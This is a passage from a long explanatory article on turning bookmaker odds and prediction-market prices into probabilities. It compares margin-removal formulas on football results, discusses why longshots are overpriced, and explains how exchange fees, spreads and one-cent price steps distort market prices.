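Shin's formula can give good probabilities even if the insider story is false, because the conversion requires only that r²/B = z p + (1 − z) p² hold approximately, whatever the reason. Bookmakers could produce a similar pattern because longshot backers care less about the odds, and Whelan finds that disagreement among ordinary customers can make longshots worse value even without insiders. In the football data, Shin's formula had a lower log-loss than the proportional formula for all five bookmakers.

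The assumption about informed bettors matters more when Shin's formula is applied to outcomes far less likely than those in the data. For a very small raw probability, the formula is approximately p = r² / (B z), so halving the raw probability cuts the corrected one to a quarter. With this race's booksum and z, a horse at decimal odds of 1,000 would have a chance of about 1 in 90,000, compared with 1 in 12,600 under the power formula. The squared term comes from the assumption that a fixed share of the money always comes from bettors who know the winner, however unlikely that winner is. Without that assumption, there is little reason to trust Shin's lower figure, even though the two formulas almost agree at odds of 40.

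## Which formula has forecast best?

Researchers test the formulas by converting the odds on thousands of past events into probabilities and comparing these with the results, since the odds on a single event can't show which formula is right. Most of these tests use football and tennis matches, because anyone can download long records of their odds and results.

### How to score a formula

If a football match has decimal odds of 1.50 on a home win, 4.20 on a draw and 6.50 on an away win, its booksum is 1.059, which is fairly typical for football.

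| Formula | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 63.0% | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| Shin | 64.3% | 22.0% | 13.7% |
| Power | 64.9% | 21.6% | 13.5% |

The log-loss penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a formula gave to the actual result. If the home team wins, the penalty is 0.462 for the proportional formula and 0.433 for the power formula. If the away team wins, the penalties are 1.929 and 1.999. A single match can't show which formula is better, but over many matches the one closest to the true chances should have the lowest average penalty. The same is true of the Brier score, which averages squared errors instead. Matter of Stats' *Removing Vig from Bookmaker Prices* compares several formulas by a logarithmic score and reports that the Brier score would have led to much the same conclusions.

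A single average doesn't show where a formula goes wrong, so researchers usually sort the converted probabilities into bins and check how often the bets in each bin won. Koning and Zijm object that binning reduces thousands of matches to a handful of data points and can't account for other facts about each match, such as a team's recent form.

They prefer a regression that predicts the log-odds of a home win from the log-odds of the converted probability. The slope of the fitted line is the calibration slope. If the formula is right, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. An intercept above 0 means, for example, that home teams given a 50% chance win more than half the time.

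Hegarty and Whelan (2024) show in *Comparing Two Methods for Testing the Efficiency of Sports Betting Markets* that regressions on proportional probabilities are a sound test of whether all bets have the same expected loss. Some earlier studies used raw probabilities instead, which made them less likely to detect the favourite-longshot bias.

### Proportional probabilities against results

In *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, Hegarty and Whelan (2023) applied the proportional formula to the 84,230 football matches in their study of margins. The average probability was 14% for the least likely tenth of the bets and 63% for the most likely tenth.

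If the formula were right, bets on longshots and favourites would both lose about 6.5% on average. Bets on the least likely group lost 17%, so they won about 11% less often than the formula implied, or roughly 12.4% of the time instead of 14%. Bets on the most likely group lost only 2%, which implies that they won about 66% of the time instead of 63%. The same calculation for tennis, using the loss rates in Hegarty and Whelan's other paper, suggests that bets on the least likely tenth won about 19% less often than the formula implied.

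Whelan (2026), in *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, found the same pattern in larger samples of 453,765 football bets and 262,638 tennis bets, running to 2025. The proportional formula therefore has a known error in both sports, in the direction that the power and Shin formulas correct.

A formula that corrects in the right direction may still not improve the forecast, because it can correct too much. Koning and Zijm tested this for Shin's formula with the bookmaker Bet365's odds on home wins in the English Premier League and Spain's La Liga, using 18 seasons and 6,840 matches for each league.

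| League and formula | Calibration slope | Intercept | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier League, proportional | 1.02 | 0.07 | 0.050 |
| Premier League, Shin | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.219 |
| La Liga, proportional | 1.09 | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| La Liga, Shin | 1.03 | 0.07 | 0.038 |

The p-value is the chance that the fitted slope and intercept would be at least this far from 1 and 0 if the formula were right. In La Liga, the fitted lines imply that home teams won about 84% of the time when the proportional formula gave them an 80% chance, and about 82% of the time when Shin's formula did.

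Koning and Zijm conclude that Shin's formula is unbiased in the Premier League and the proportional formula is not, but the evidence for that contrast is thin. They rejected a formula only if its p-value was below 0.01, and both formulas pass the basic Premier League test by that standard. The proportional formula fails only after they add the home team's recent form and whether the match fell on a weekend to the test, which lowers its p-value to 0.007. The p-value for Shin's formula falls to 0.035, so it would also fail at the more common threshold of 0.05.

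In La Liga, both formulas failed clearly when a flexible curve replaced the straight line. Home favourites won more often than either formula predicted, while unlikely home wins happened about as often as predicted. Both formulas raise the probabilities of favourites and lower those of longshots together, so neither can fully fix an error that affects only favourites.

According to Koning and Zijm's literature review, two earlier comparisons also favoured Shin's formula over the proportional one. Erik Štrumbelj's *On determining probability forecasts from betting odds* (2014) is one of the few papers to apply Shin's formula to football. Clarke, Kovalchik and Ingram (2017) compared four formulas on tennis, horse racing and greyhound racing.

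### Five bookmakers and 90,014 matches

Goto and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, on football matches from the 2012 to 2024 seasons. The table gives the log-loss of each formula, with the lowest in bold. "Shin by outcome" applies Shin's method to each outcome as a separate two-outcome event. The last column gives the exponent that best fits past results when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

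| Bookmaker | Proportional | Shin | Shin by outcome | Power | Equal-profitability | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet365 | 1.00372 | 1.00336 | 1.00362 | **1.00334** | 1.00341 | 1.08 |
| Bet&Win | 1.00417 | 1.00356 | 1.00368 | 1.00350 | **1.00349** | 1.12 |
| Interwetten | 1.00575 | 1.00477 | 1.00479 | 1.00455 | **1.00449** | 1.15 |
| Pinnacle | 1.00449 | 1.00432 | 1.00430 | 1.00431 | **1.00428** | 1.06 |
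| William Hill | 1.00425 | 1.00360 | 1.00404 | **1.00349** | 1.00359 | 1.12 |

The proportional formula came last at all five bookmakers. Goto and colleagues' own equal-profitability method came first at three, and they report that those wins are statistically significant. The power formula was significantly better than their method at the other two, and Shin's formula also beat their method at Bet365.

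It is hard to name a winner among the corrected formulas. At Bet&Win, the equal-profitability method leads the power formula by 0.00001, the smallest difference the table can show. The five bookmakers also priced many of the same matches, so their results are not five independent tests. The comparison would be more convincing if the researchers had not been testing a method of their own.

The fitted exponents help explain the results. An exponent of 1 would make the proportional formula correct. At 1.12, an outcome with four times the raw probability of another is about 4.7 times as likely. The proportional formula trails the best formula by the least at Pinnacle (0.00021), which has the lowest exponent, and by the most at Interwetten (0.00126), which has the highest. The proportional formula, which is the simplest, therefore loses little accuracy when a bookmaker's longshots are only slightly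 overpriced.

Goto and colleagues also compared their one-exponent model with two standard statistical models that have more adjustable parts. The one-exponent model had a lower log-loss at all five bookmakers, by between 0.002 and 0.004. These differences are larger than any in the table above, so extra flexibility raised log-loss more than a poor choice of formula did.

### How much do the gaps matter?

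A forecaster who gave each of the three results a one-third chance would have a log-loss of 1.099. Using Bet365's odds, converted with the proportional formula, lowers that by about 0.095. Switching to the power formula lowers it by another 0.0004, which raises the typical probability given to the actual result (the geometric mean) from 36.65% to 36.67%.

Nearly all of the forecasting value is in the odds themselves. Whelan's 2026 slides compare them with Elo ratings, which score teams on their past results. The ratings explained 9.1% of the variation in match results, and proportional probabilities explained 12.1%. Adding the ratings to the odds raised the 12.1% by only 0.03 percentage points. Odds also become somewhat more accurate as a match approaches. In the Matter of Stats comparison, no formula applied to opening prices produced the best estimates.

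The differences between formulas can still matter to someone who uses the probabilities for another purpose. Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, looked at research that uses odds to measure how uncertain a match is, and found that these differences were large enough to produce contradictory conclusions.

A small gap in average log-loss is also a poor guide to errors on longshots. Suppose the power formula is right that runner E, at decimal odds of 40, has a 0.65% chance of winning the five-runner race. The proportional formula gives 2.1%, more than three times the true chance. This error adds only 0.007 to the expected log-loss of a forecast of whether E will win. That is about 18 times the gap at Bet365, but it would barely affect an average taken mostly over more likely outcomes.

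### Draws and the case for the proportional formula

Goto and colleagues also added up each formula's draw probabilities and compared the total with the actual number of draws. Every formula that corrects for the favourite-longshot bias tended to predict too few draws. The shortfall was statistically significant for Shin's formula at one bookmaker, for the power and equal-profitability formulas at three, and for the outcome-by-outcome version of Shin's formula at all five. The proportional formula's total did not differ significantly from the actual number at any bookmaker.

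The likely reason is that bookmakers overprice draws less than they overprice wins by weak teams. A draw is rarely the most likely result, so the corrected formulas reduce its probability as if it were a longshot. In the match at the start of this section, the proportional formula gives the draw 22.5% and the power formula gives it 21.6%. If all 90,014 matches had the same odds as that one, the power formula would predict about 800 fewer draws.

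Hegarty and Whelan's football data support this explanation. Among bets with similar estimated chances, a dollar on the draw returned about 2.5 cents more than a dollar on the home team. Koning and Zijm cite Deschamps and Gergaud (2007), who found a reversed bias for draws in English football. Goto and colleagues suggest fitting one exponent for draws and another for wins. None of the odds-only formulas can do this, because they use only an outcome's price and the prices of its rivals.

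The draw totals are limited evidence for the proportional formula. A correct total doesn't show that the formula identified which matches were likely to be drawn, and the formula's higher log-loss means it did worse overall.

A better argument from its defenders is that the formula is exact when every outcome carries the same margin. In *Calculating the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*, Whelan considers it a generally useful guide but acknowledges that betting markets usually don't meet this condition.

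Some do, however. In Asian handicap betting, the bookmaker deducts goals from the stronger team's score before settling bets, and refunds the bets if the adjusted score is level. Specialist bookmakers such as Pinnacle, which have low margins and accept bets from well-informed customers, dominate this market. Hegarty and Whelan converted handicap odds for the same 84,230 matches into probabilities by assuming, as the proportional formula does, that bets on either team had the same expected loss. Where a refund was possible, they also used past refund rates.

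These probabilities matched the results closely, and the slope in a regression was not significantly different from 1. Bets with about a 26% chance of winning lost 3.5% of stakes, and the bets most likely to win lost 4.1%. In the ordinary market on home wins, draws and away wins, bets with a 26% chance lost 9.4%, and bets with a 48% chance lost 6.1%. Since both sets of odds cover the same matches, the difference must come from how the bookmakers price the two markets and who bets in them.

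In his slides, Whelan also reports that American bookmakers' odds on which team will win show no favourite-longshot bias in NBA basketball or Major League Baseball, although they do in ice hockey and American football. He suggests this is because basketball and baseball have so many games that bookmakers compete hard for customers who bet on them every night. In markets like these, a power or Shin correction would needlessly lower the longshots' probabilities.

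### Few of these tests reach real longshots

Even the least likely tenth of Hegarty and Whelan's football bets had an average chance of about 14%. At that level, the formulas' probabilities differ by about a percentage point. For a horse at odds of 40, they differ by a factor of three, but few football outcomes are that unlikely.

Horse races could provide a much sharper test. Over 1,000 races with the same odds as the five-runner race, the proportional formula predicts 21 wins for runner E, the odds-ratio formula predicts 14, and the power and Shin formulas both predict six or seven. Chance alone would rarely produce 21 wins when six or seven were expected. Runner B's record would help to choose between the power and Shin formulas, which predict 111 and 153 wins for B respectively.

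Clarke, Kovalchik and Ingram's comparison comes closest to such a test, because it includes horses and greyhounds. It ranks Shin's formula above the proportional one, as the football results do. But an overall ranking can depend mostly on favourites and middling runners, so it doesn't establish how accurate Shin's formula is at odds of 40 or 100.

Whelan's slides also show that bets on longshots lose more money than bets on favourites in horse racing and in golf, where many players have only a small chance of winning a tournament. This is evidence that the proportional formula overstates longshots' chances in those markets, but it doesn't establish how large the correction should be. The choice of formula is likely to matter most in large fields. *Field Size and Margins Across Markets* (Whelan, 2026) shows that the average overround in horse racing rises with the number of runners, so the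 races with the most outsiders also tend to have the most margin to remove.

Tennis has no draws and more one-sided contests. In *Estimating the Implied Probabilities in the Tennis Betting Market*, Candila and Scognamillo designed a formula to remain unbiased even when one player is a heavy underdog, and they report that it forecast better than the alternatives. They tested it in-sample, on the same matches they used to fit it, which tends to make a new method look better than it is. In a published comment under the same title, Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar (2023) note that the formula matters most for matches with a heavy favourite, where the usual conversions may understate the favourite's chance.

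Goto and colleagues offer some evidence from forecasts made in advance. They used the equal-profitability method in their entries to an annual contest for predicting American college basketball tournaments, and finished in the top tenth in five of nine competitions. Their entries also involved other data processing, and they acknowledge that they can't attribute the results to the formula.

Without a direct test on longshots, one option is to use the exponents that Goto and colleagues fitted to football. Applying them to the five-runner race and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives runner E a chance of between 1.3% and 1.7%, about twice the power formula's figure and somewhat below the proportional formula's 2.1%. But those exponents come from three-outcome matches with much smaller overrounds, and the football results don't show that they still hold at odds of 40.

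## Why are unlikely outcomes overpriced?

The exponents fitted to football odds show how much bookmakers overpriced longshots, but not why. The reason matters when applying a correction outside the market it came from. If people misjudge small chances in much the same way everywhere, one correction might work for horses, elections and scientific milestones. But each market may need its own correction if the overpricing depends on how the market works or how much its traders disagree.

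*The Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008), a handbook chapter, reviews the many theories economists have proposed. In Shin's theory, bookmakers shorten the odds on longshots to protect themselves from insiders. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bias also appears in American pool betting, where no bookmaker sets the odds.

### Misjudged chances or a taste for risk

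People who back longshots may know that the bet is poor value but enjoy the chance of a big win. Or they may overestimate their horse's chance of winning. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, point out that returns on bets on the winner can't show which explanation is right, because any pattern of returns is consistent with both some taste for risk and some pattern of misjudgment.

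If misjudgment is the cause, the curve fitted to American races implies that bettors treat a 10% chance as 11.4% and a 1% chance as 1.6%. By the same curve, a 3-cent price on the four-year contract would imply a chance of about 2.1%.

They used combination bets to separate the two accounts. An exacta pays out if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. Suppose horse A has decimal odds of 5 and horse B has odds of 10. If we ignore the track's cut, bettors act as if A has a 20% chance of winning and B has a 10% chance. If A wins, B's perceived chance of coming second is 10% out of the remaining 80%, or 12.5%. The perceived chance of A first and B second is therefore 20% × 12.5% = 2.5%, which gives decimal odds of 40. The same calculation for B first and A second gives odds of 45.

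If bettors overprice unlikely outcomes because they like risk, they should accept equally poor value on an exacta at 40 and a single horse at 40, since the two bets are equally risky. This explanation predicts shorter odds on exactas than the misjudgment explanation does. In the data, the average odds on such exactas were 40 and 45, as the misjudgment explanation predicts.

| Bet | Number of bets | Misjudgment closer to actual price | Average error, misjudgment | Average error, taste for risk |
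|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta (first two in order) | 197,551 | 57.9% | 28% | 34% |
| Quinella (first two in either order) | 70,169 | 54.0% | 36% | 39% |
| Trifecta (first three in order) | 137,756 | 71.1% | 57% | 100% |

Misjudgment fits better than the other account in all three comparisons, though only slightly better for quinellas. Snowberg and Wolfers note that neither account explains exacta prices well at long odds, where a correction matters most.

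The test also assumes that bettors judge each stage of a combination separately. If they misjudge the combined chance in one step, the misjudgment account predicts the same prices as a taste for risk. The results therefore favour misjudgment that occurs stage by stage. They count against theories based on insiders or disagreement only if bettors treat a combination as a single bet.

Better-informed bettors could remove the bias by backing favourites. Snowberg and Wolfers suggest they don't because the errors are too small to profit from. Even bets on favourites lost money on average after the track's cut.

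### Judgments pulled towards equal shares

Misjudgment may also depend on how a question is presented. The psychologist Craig Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen argued that people who assign probabilities to a list of options start by giving each option an equal share and then adjust too little. Mantovani and Filippin, in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, cite experiments by Ulrich Sonnemann and co-authors (2013) on biases caused by how a market divides up the possible outcomes.

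Suppose traders give 98% of the weight to their evidence and 2% to an equal split of probability among the listed options. In a yes/no market, an equal share is 50%, so they would judge a 1% chance to be about 2%. If the same event were one of 20 options, an equal share would be 5%, and they would judge its chance to be 1.08%. The correction would therefore need to depend on the number of options as well as the price.

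### Disagreement among traders with limited budgets

Longshots can be overpriced even if traders' beliefs are right on average. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, shows this for traders who disagree about an event's chance, care only about their expected winnings and stake their whole budget. The economist Mukhtar Ali had derived the same result for two-horse races in 1977 and suggested that it might explain the favourite-longshot bias.

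Let p be the price of YES, and let S be the share of the money held by traders who think the chance is higher than p. These traders spend everything on YES, so each dollar buys 1/p contracts. The others spend everything on NO, and each of their dollars buys 1/(1 − p) contracts. Every YES needs a matching NO, so

S / p = (1 − S) / (1 − p), which gives S = p

The price therefore settles where it equals the share of money held by traders who think the chance is higher. At 3 cents, 3% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 3%, and the other 97% belongs to people who think it is lower. NO costs 97 cents, so it takes about 32 dollars from pessimists to match each dollar from optimists.

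If beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 4%, for example, the average belief is 2% but the price is about 3.8 cents. A price of 3 cents would result from beliefs spread evenly between 0% and about 3.1%, with an average of 1.5%.

Other spreads of belief are possible, and Manski works out how far the average can be from the price, assuming that beliefs are unrelated to budgets:

- The average is lowest if a share p of traders hold beliefs just above p and everyone else thinks the event is impossible. The average is then close to p × p, or p².
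- The average is highest if a share p of traders are certain the event will happen and everyone else's belief is just below p. The average is then close to p + (1 − p) × p, or 2p − p².

A price of 3 cents is therefore compatible with an average belief anywhere from 0.09% to 5.9%. Manski notes that prices near zero are more informative about the average belief than prices near 50 cents, where the range is 25% to 75%. This is true in percentage points, but the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom is about 66 at 3 cents, compared with 3 at 50 cents.

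These limits apply to traders' beliefs, not to the true chance. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objects that the case for prediction markets is that prices predict events well, which they could do without matching traders' average belief. The objection is fair when there is a long record of outcomes to check prices against. New kinds of questions have no such record, so the link between prices and beliefs matters more for them.

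### When the price equals the average belief

Few people stake everything they have on a small disagreement with the market. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replace this assumption with logarithmic utility, under which doubling your wealth is always worth the same to you, however rich you are. A trader with wealth y who believes the chance is q then buys

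y × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

contracts, with a negative number meaning a bet on NO. The size of the bet is proportional to the gap between belief and price, so someone who disagrees twice as much bets twice as much. Bets on the two sides balance when the average gap is zero, which happens when the price equals the average belief. This holds for any spread of beliefs, symmetric or not, as long as beliefs are unrelated to wealth.

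Gjerstad shows that if traders' beliefs are symmetric around their average, unlikely outcomes are overpriced when traders are somewhat less cautious about risk than those with logarithmic utility, and underpriced when they are more cautious. Typical estimates of people's caution fall on both sides of the logarithmic case, so we can't use them to predict whether unlikely outcomes will be overpriced.

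Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's case a worst case. In their simulations, when beliefs spanned ten percentage points, the price was usually within one point of the average belief. A one-point error is small at a price of 50 cents, but it is a third of a 3-cent price. They also warn that prices near zero or one dollar may be less reliable.

They also compared prices with stated beliefs, using a free contest in which an average of 1,320 players estimated each team's chance of winning American football games. Real-money prices tended to be further from 50% than the players' average estimate, the opposite of what Ali and Manski's theory predicts. The contest players were not the traders, so this is only indirect evidence about what traders believed.

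He and Treich (2017), in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, prove that logarithmic utility is the only kind that makes the price equal the average belief for every spread of beliefs. With other kinds, the price can be above or below the average belief. In one of their examples, traders are less cautious than traders with logarithmic utility, three quarters of them think the chance is 10%, and the rest think it is 90%. The average belief is 30%, but the price is 27.2 cents, so the longshot is underpriced.

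Even if traders have logarithmic utility, the price can differ from their average belief when wealth and beliefs are related, because richer traders have more influence on the price. Suppose 1% of traders put the chance of an event at 50% and the others put it at 2%. If all are equally rich, the price is 2.5 cents, which matches the average belief. If the 1% are each five times as rich as the others, the price is 4.3 cents.

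Mantovani and Filippin tested whether traders' caution affects prices in a laboratory experiment with 440 participants. They placed more cautious and less cautious participants in separate markets. In one condition, the average belief justified by the participants' information was 29%. Theory predicted a price of 29 if traders had logarithmic utility and 45 if they cared only about expected winnings. But caution had no significant effect on prices. When participants could trade continuously and see each other's offers, prices settled close to the average justified belief. This supports reading prices as average beliefs, but the experiment included no event whose average belief was near 3%.

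### Information that prices absorb too slowly

Prices can also lag behind what bettors collectively know. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* attributes the bias in pool betting to bettors not knowing the final odds when they bet.

Suppose two horses seem equally good, and ten bettors each have a private tip that is right 60% of the time. Each bettor follows their tip, and six back A while four back B. The pool's prices then imply a 60% chance for A. But each tip multiplies the odds in favor of the horse it names by 1.5, and A has two more tips than B, so the odds are 2.25 to 1 in A's favor, which is a 69% chance. B's chance is therefore 31%, but its price implies 40%. Bettors who saw this split before the race would want to switch to A, but by then the pool has closed.

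Whether the pool overprices the longshot or the favourite depends on how good the tips are. If they are right only 51% of the time, the same split gives A a 52% chance. The pool then overprices the favourite, because the split is mostly due to luck.

This explanation applies less directly to an exchange, where traders can see the price and keep trading. He and Treich describe later work by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which prices respond too little even to public news, because traders disagree and have limited budgets. For example, suppose beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so Manski's rule gives a price of 50 cents. Strong evidence then multiplies everyone's odds on the event by nine. A trader who was at 50% moves to 90%, but the price rises only to 75 cents, because 75% of traders now put the chance above 75%. NO costs 25 cents, although the median trader gives it a 10% chance.

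In fixed-odds betting, prices need not follow the amounts staked. Whelan shows that disagreement among customers can still produce the bias if competing bookmakers dislike risk.

### Markets with no bias or the opposite bias

A review by Newall and Cortis (2021), *Are Sports Bettors Biased toward Longshots, Favorites, or Both?*, found that bettors overvalue longshots in some sports and favourites in others. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) cites studies that found a reverse bias, with favourites overpriced, in bets on which team will win in American baseball and ice hockey, and in some bets on the margin of victory. Whelan's slides point to overpriced longshots in ice hockey, so the evidence is mixed.

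Horse racing has exceptions too. Snowberg and Wolfers cite two studies that together covered 5,343 races in Hong Kong and 1,738 in Japan and found no bias. If people everywhere misjudge small chances, something in these markets must cancel the effect.

The Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange best known for its election contracts, are the most relevant exception for prediction markets. Bürgi and colleagues report that Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz found no favourite-longshot bias there. Iowa limited how much each trader could stake, so Manski's assumption of small, fixed budgets should have been unusually realistic. It also charged no fees, so traders could profit from smaller overpricing of longshots than at a racetrack.

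But fees can't fully explain the overpricing. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) found that longshot purchases on Polymarket lost money even in markets without reported fees. The losses appeared at every level of trader experience, and people who repeatedly bought longshots did about as badly as other longshot buyers. This counts against blaming the bias on beginners or a small group of habitual losers.

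### What the cause means for a correction

A correction based on past prices works best if unlikely outcomes are overpriced because traders misjudge probabilities. If traders treat a 1% chance as 1.6% whatever the subject, a curve fitted to thousands of settled contracts could also correct a price on a new question. The same is true if traders overpay because they have a stable taste for risk.

Even then, the price can depend on whether people judge an event as a whole or step by step. Suppose an event requires two independent steps, each with a 10% chance. On the racetrack curve, traders who judge the steps separately would price it at 1.3 cents, and traders who judge the 1% chance as a whole would price it at 1.6 cents. A correction for single contracts may also fail on combinations of them. Moshrefi found that Kalshi's combined bets on several games cost more than the product of the individual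 prices, even when those prices were well calibrated.

If disagreement causes the overpricing, a fitted curve is less likely to work for new questions, because the error depends on how widely traders' beliefs are spread and who has the money. Two contracts priced at 3 cents can need different corrections. If all traders agree, their average belief is 3%, but if their beliefs are spread evenly upward from zero, the average is 1.5% under Manski's assumptions. A curve fitted to football would work for a new question only if traders disagreed about it in a similar way. Past prices can't establish that, so asking traders for their own probabilities would help more.

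Similarly, a correction learned from a betting pool that closes before the race may not suit an exchange where people can trade for years.

In real markets, the bias probably has several causes. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce Kalshi's pattern by assuming that traders disagree modestly and tend to overstate small chances slightly, so only part of a correction fitted to Kalshi might carry over to new questions. A fitted correction is therefore safest when used on the same exchange, for questions with a similar format and time to settlement, and after being checked on contracts not used to fit it.

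## How do fees, spreads and minimum price steps distort a prediction-market price?

A correction fitted to an exchange's past prices has to be applied to a particular price, and an exchange offers several. A bookmaker quotes one price per outcome, which includes its whole margin. On an exchange, the costs are separate. Makers set the spread by competing with each other, and the exchange usually charges its fee on top, so the price doesn't include it. The exchange also sets the smallest step by which prices can move.

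An exchange shows a price at which you could sell as well as one at which you could buy, which a bookmaker seldom does. The market's probability for an outcome lies between those two prices, the bid and the ask. A bookmaker's customer has to add up the probabilities implied by the odds on every outcome to work out the margin. A few exchanges include their fee in the price, as bookmakers do. ForecastEx builds in a one-cent fee, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Fees*, so its YES and NO prices always add up to $1.01.

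### What the exchanges charge

Until April 2025, Kalshi charged takers the following fee per contract, where P is the price in dollars:

fee = 0.07 × P × (1 − P)

In an early fee schedule filed with its American regulator, Kalshi described its trading fee as a percentage of expected earnings. A buyer at price P can earn at most 1 − P, and the price implies a probability P of earning it, so the expected earnings are P × (1 − P). Makers paid no fee.

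The fee in cents is highest when the price is 50 cents, at 1.75 cents. As a share of the price, the fee is 7% × (1 − P), which falls as the price rises, from 6.7% at 4 cents to 3.5% at 50 cents and 0.14% at 98 cents. Someone who buys YES at 4 cents therefore pays a rate almost 50 times as high as someone who buys NO at 98 cents.

Since then Kalshi has added maker fees in some markets. Kalshi's *Fees* also notes that special events such as elections and championships often have their own rates. *Series Fee Changes*, from the data company Allium, gives the published formula as 0.07 for takers and 0.0175 for makers, each multiplied by a factor that Kalshi can change for any group of markets. On the standard schedule, that factor is 1 for takers and 0 for makers.

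Polymarket uses the same formula with rates that depend on the subject, and only takers pay. It announced new rates from 20 November 2026, which raised the rate for technology and election markets from 0.04 to 0.05 and cut the rate for economics from 0.05 to 0.01. It charges nothing on geopolitics. Other companies charge a flat amount. InGame's (2026) guide to fees as of late August lists Robinhood at 2 cents per contract and calls such fees "quietly expensive on longshots".

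| Taker fee as a share of the price | At 4 cents | At 50 cents | At 98 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, standard rate | 6.7% | 3.5% | 0.14% |
| Polymarket, technology and elections | 4.8% | 2.5% | 0.10% |
| Polymarket, economics | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Robinhood, flat 2 cents | 50% | 4% | 2% |

Rounding used to matter for very small orders. Kalshi's formula gave a fee of 0.27 cents on a single contract at 4 cents, but Kalshi rounded the total fee up to the next cent, so the trader paid 1 cent, a quarter of the contract's price. On an order of 100 contracts, the rounding added almost nothing. According to Kalshi's *Fee Rounding*, the exchange now rounds fees up to the next millionth of a dollar and pays back accumulated rounding.

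### Do fees move the price itself?

A fee deters buyers of both YES and NO, so it doesn't necessarily push the price in either direction. *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) starts from a model in which the price without fees equals the true probability. Traders in the model have logarithmic utility, and their beliefs are spread symmetrically around that probability.

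He then adds a flat fee F to every contract. People still buy YES only if they put the chance above p + F, and NO only if they put it below p − F. The fee drives away everyone in between, and these are the traders whose beliefs are closest to the truth.

According to Whelan's abstract, fees on winnings generally move the price away from the average belief, but equal trading fees on both sides do not. His own calculations show that the claim about equal fees is an approximation, which is good for mid-range prices and poor for prices near 0 or 100 cents. In his model, for a given gap between belief and cost, a trader buys fewer contracts when cost × (1 − cost) is larger. If the price is 10 cents and the fee is 1 cent, YES costs 11 cents and NO costs 91 cents, so cost × (1 − cost) is 0.098 for YES and 0.082 for NO. Traders with the same gap between belief and cost therefore buy about 16% fewer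 YES contracts than NO contracts, and the price has to fall below the true chance before the two sides balance.

With the beliefs Whelan assumes, a flat 1-cent fee puts the prices of the cheapest contracts about 15% below the true chance. Kalshi's formula puts them only about 3% below, because its fee shrinks with the price. On a 3-cent contract, that 3% gap is less than a tenth of a cent, which is small enough to ignore.

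The exchange PredictIt, for example, takes 10% of the profit on a winning trade, according to Prediction Hunt. In Whelan's model, a flat fee on winnings also pushes the prices of unlikely outcomes below their true probabilities, but he constructs another schedule, with lower fees on winning longshots, that pushes them above. The direction of the distortion therefore depends on the fee schedule, though he finds that the effect is generally modest at realistic rates.

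Fees have a much larger effect on returns. Suppose the price of YES is 4 cents, the true chance is 4% and the fee is a flat 1 cent per contract. A buyer of YES pays 5 cents for something worth 4 and loses 20% on average. A buyer of NO pays 97 cents for something worth 96 and loses about 1%. Longshot buyers lose far more per dollar, as in the favourite-longshot bias, even though the price is perfectly calibrated.

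A correction taken from a study of returns can lower a longshot's price too far. If the study deducted fees, part of the loss it reports on longshots is the fee, and the correction should leave that part out. Win rates should be compared with the price before the fee.

### Reading the four-year contract

On the four-year contract, a taker can buy YES for 4 cents or NO for 98 cents. From these prices, the margin-removal formulas give a chance of YES between 2.3% and 3.9%. The additive and Shin formulas both give 3.0%, which is the midpoint of the bid and the ask. When Polymarket displays a midpoint, it has in effect already applied the additive formula, so a reader who applies another margin-removal formula to that figure corrects for the spread twice.

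YES costs 4.27 cents including Kalshi's old fee, so buying it makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above about 4.3%. NO costs 98.14 cents with the fee, so buying that makes sense only below about 1.9%. Anyone whose estimate falls between those figures would expect to lose money on either trade, even before counting the interest lost while the money is tied up. Without the fee the range would be 2% to 4%, so most of its width comes from the spread.

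The range covers the beliefs that give a trader no profitable trade at the posted prices, and the true chance can still lie outside it if the traders are wrong. It also leaves out makers, who post their own offers. Someone who puts the chance at 3.8% could offer to buy YES at 3 cents. If nobody has done so, that is weak evidence that nobody holds that view, because the expected gain is less than a cent per contract and the offer might go unfilled for months.

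### Why the last trade misleads

In the May 2025 inflation market, Kalshi displayed a 28% chance, based on the last trade, but a buyer of YES had to pay 32 cents. Because the bid was also 28 cents, Bürgi and colleagues infer that the last taker had probably accepted a maker's offer to buy YES. If the next taker had bought YES instead, the displayed chance would have risen to 32% even if no one's estimate had changed. On the four-year contract, the same switch between selling and buying would move the displayed chance back and forth between 2% and 4%.

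The best offers may be for very small amounts. In the inflation market, a taker could buy only $33.60 worth of YES at 32 cents before the price rose to 33 cents, where $3,336 worth was available. Only $16.80 worth of NO was on offer at 72 cents, so anyone could have changed the best bid, and with it the midpoint, by spending that much.

Many markets are this small. In Bürgi and colleagues' data, which leave out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading, the median contract had $8,982 of trading in total and the median trade was $35. In a quiet market, the last trade may also predate the latest news. The current bid and ask, with the amounts on offer at each, are a better starting point than its price.

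### Few prices exist below 5 cents

In the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi's traders could set prices only in whole cents from 1 to 99. One-cent steps are fine enough for an event with a chance near 50%, where each step changes the log-odds by about 0.04. Moving from 1 cent to 2 cents changes the log-odds by 0.70, more than 17 times as much. Only four prices are possible below 5 cents, and any move between them raises the price by at least a third or lowers it by at least a quarter.

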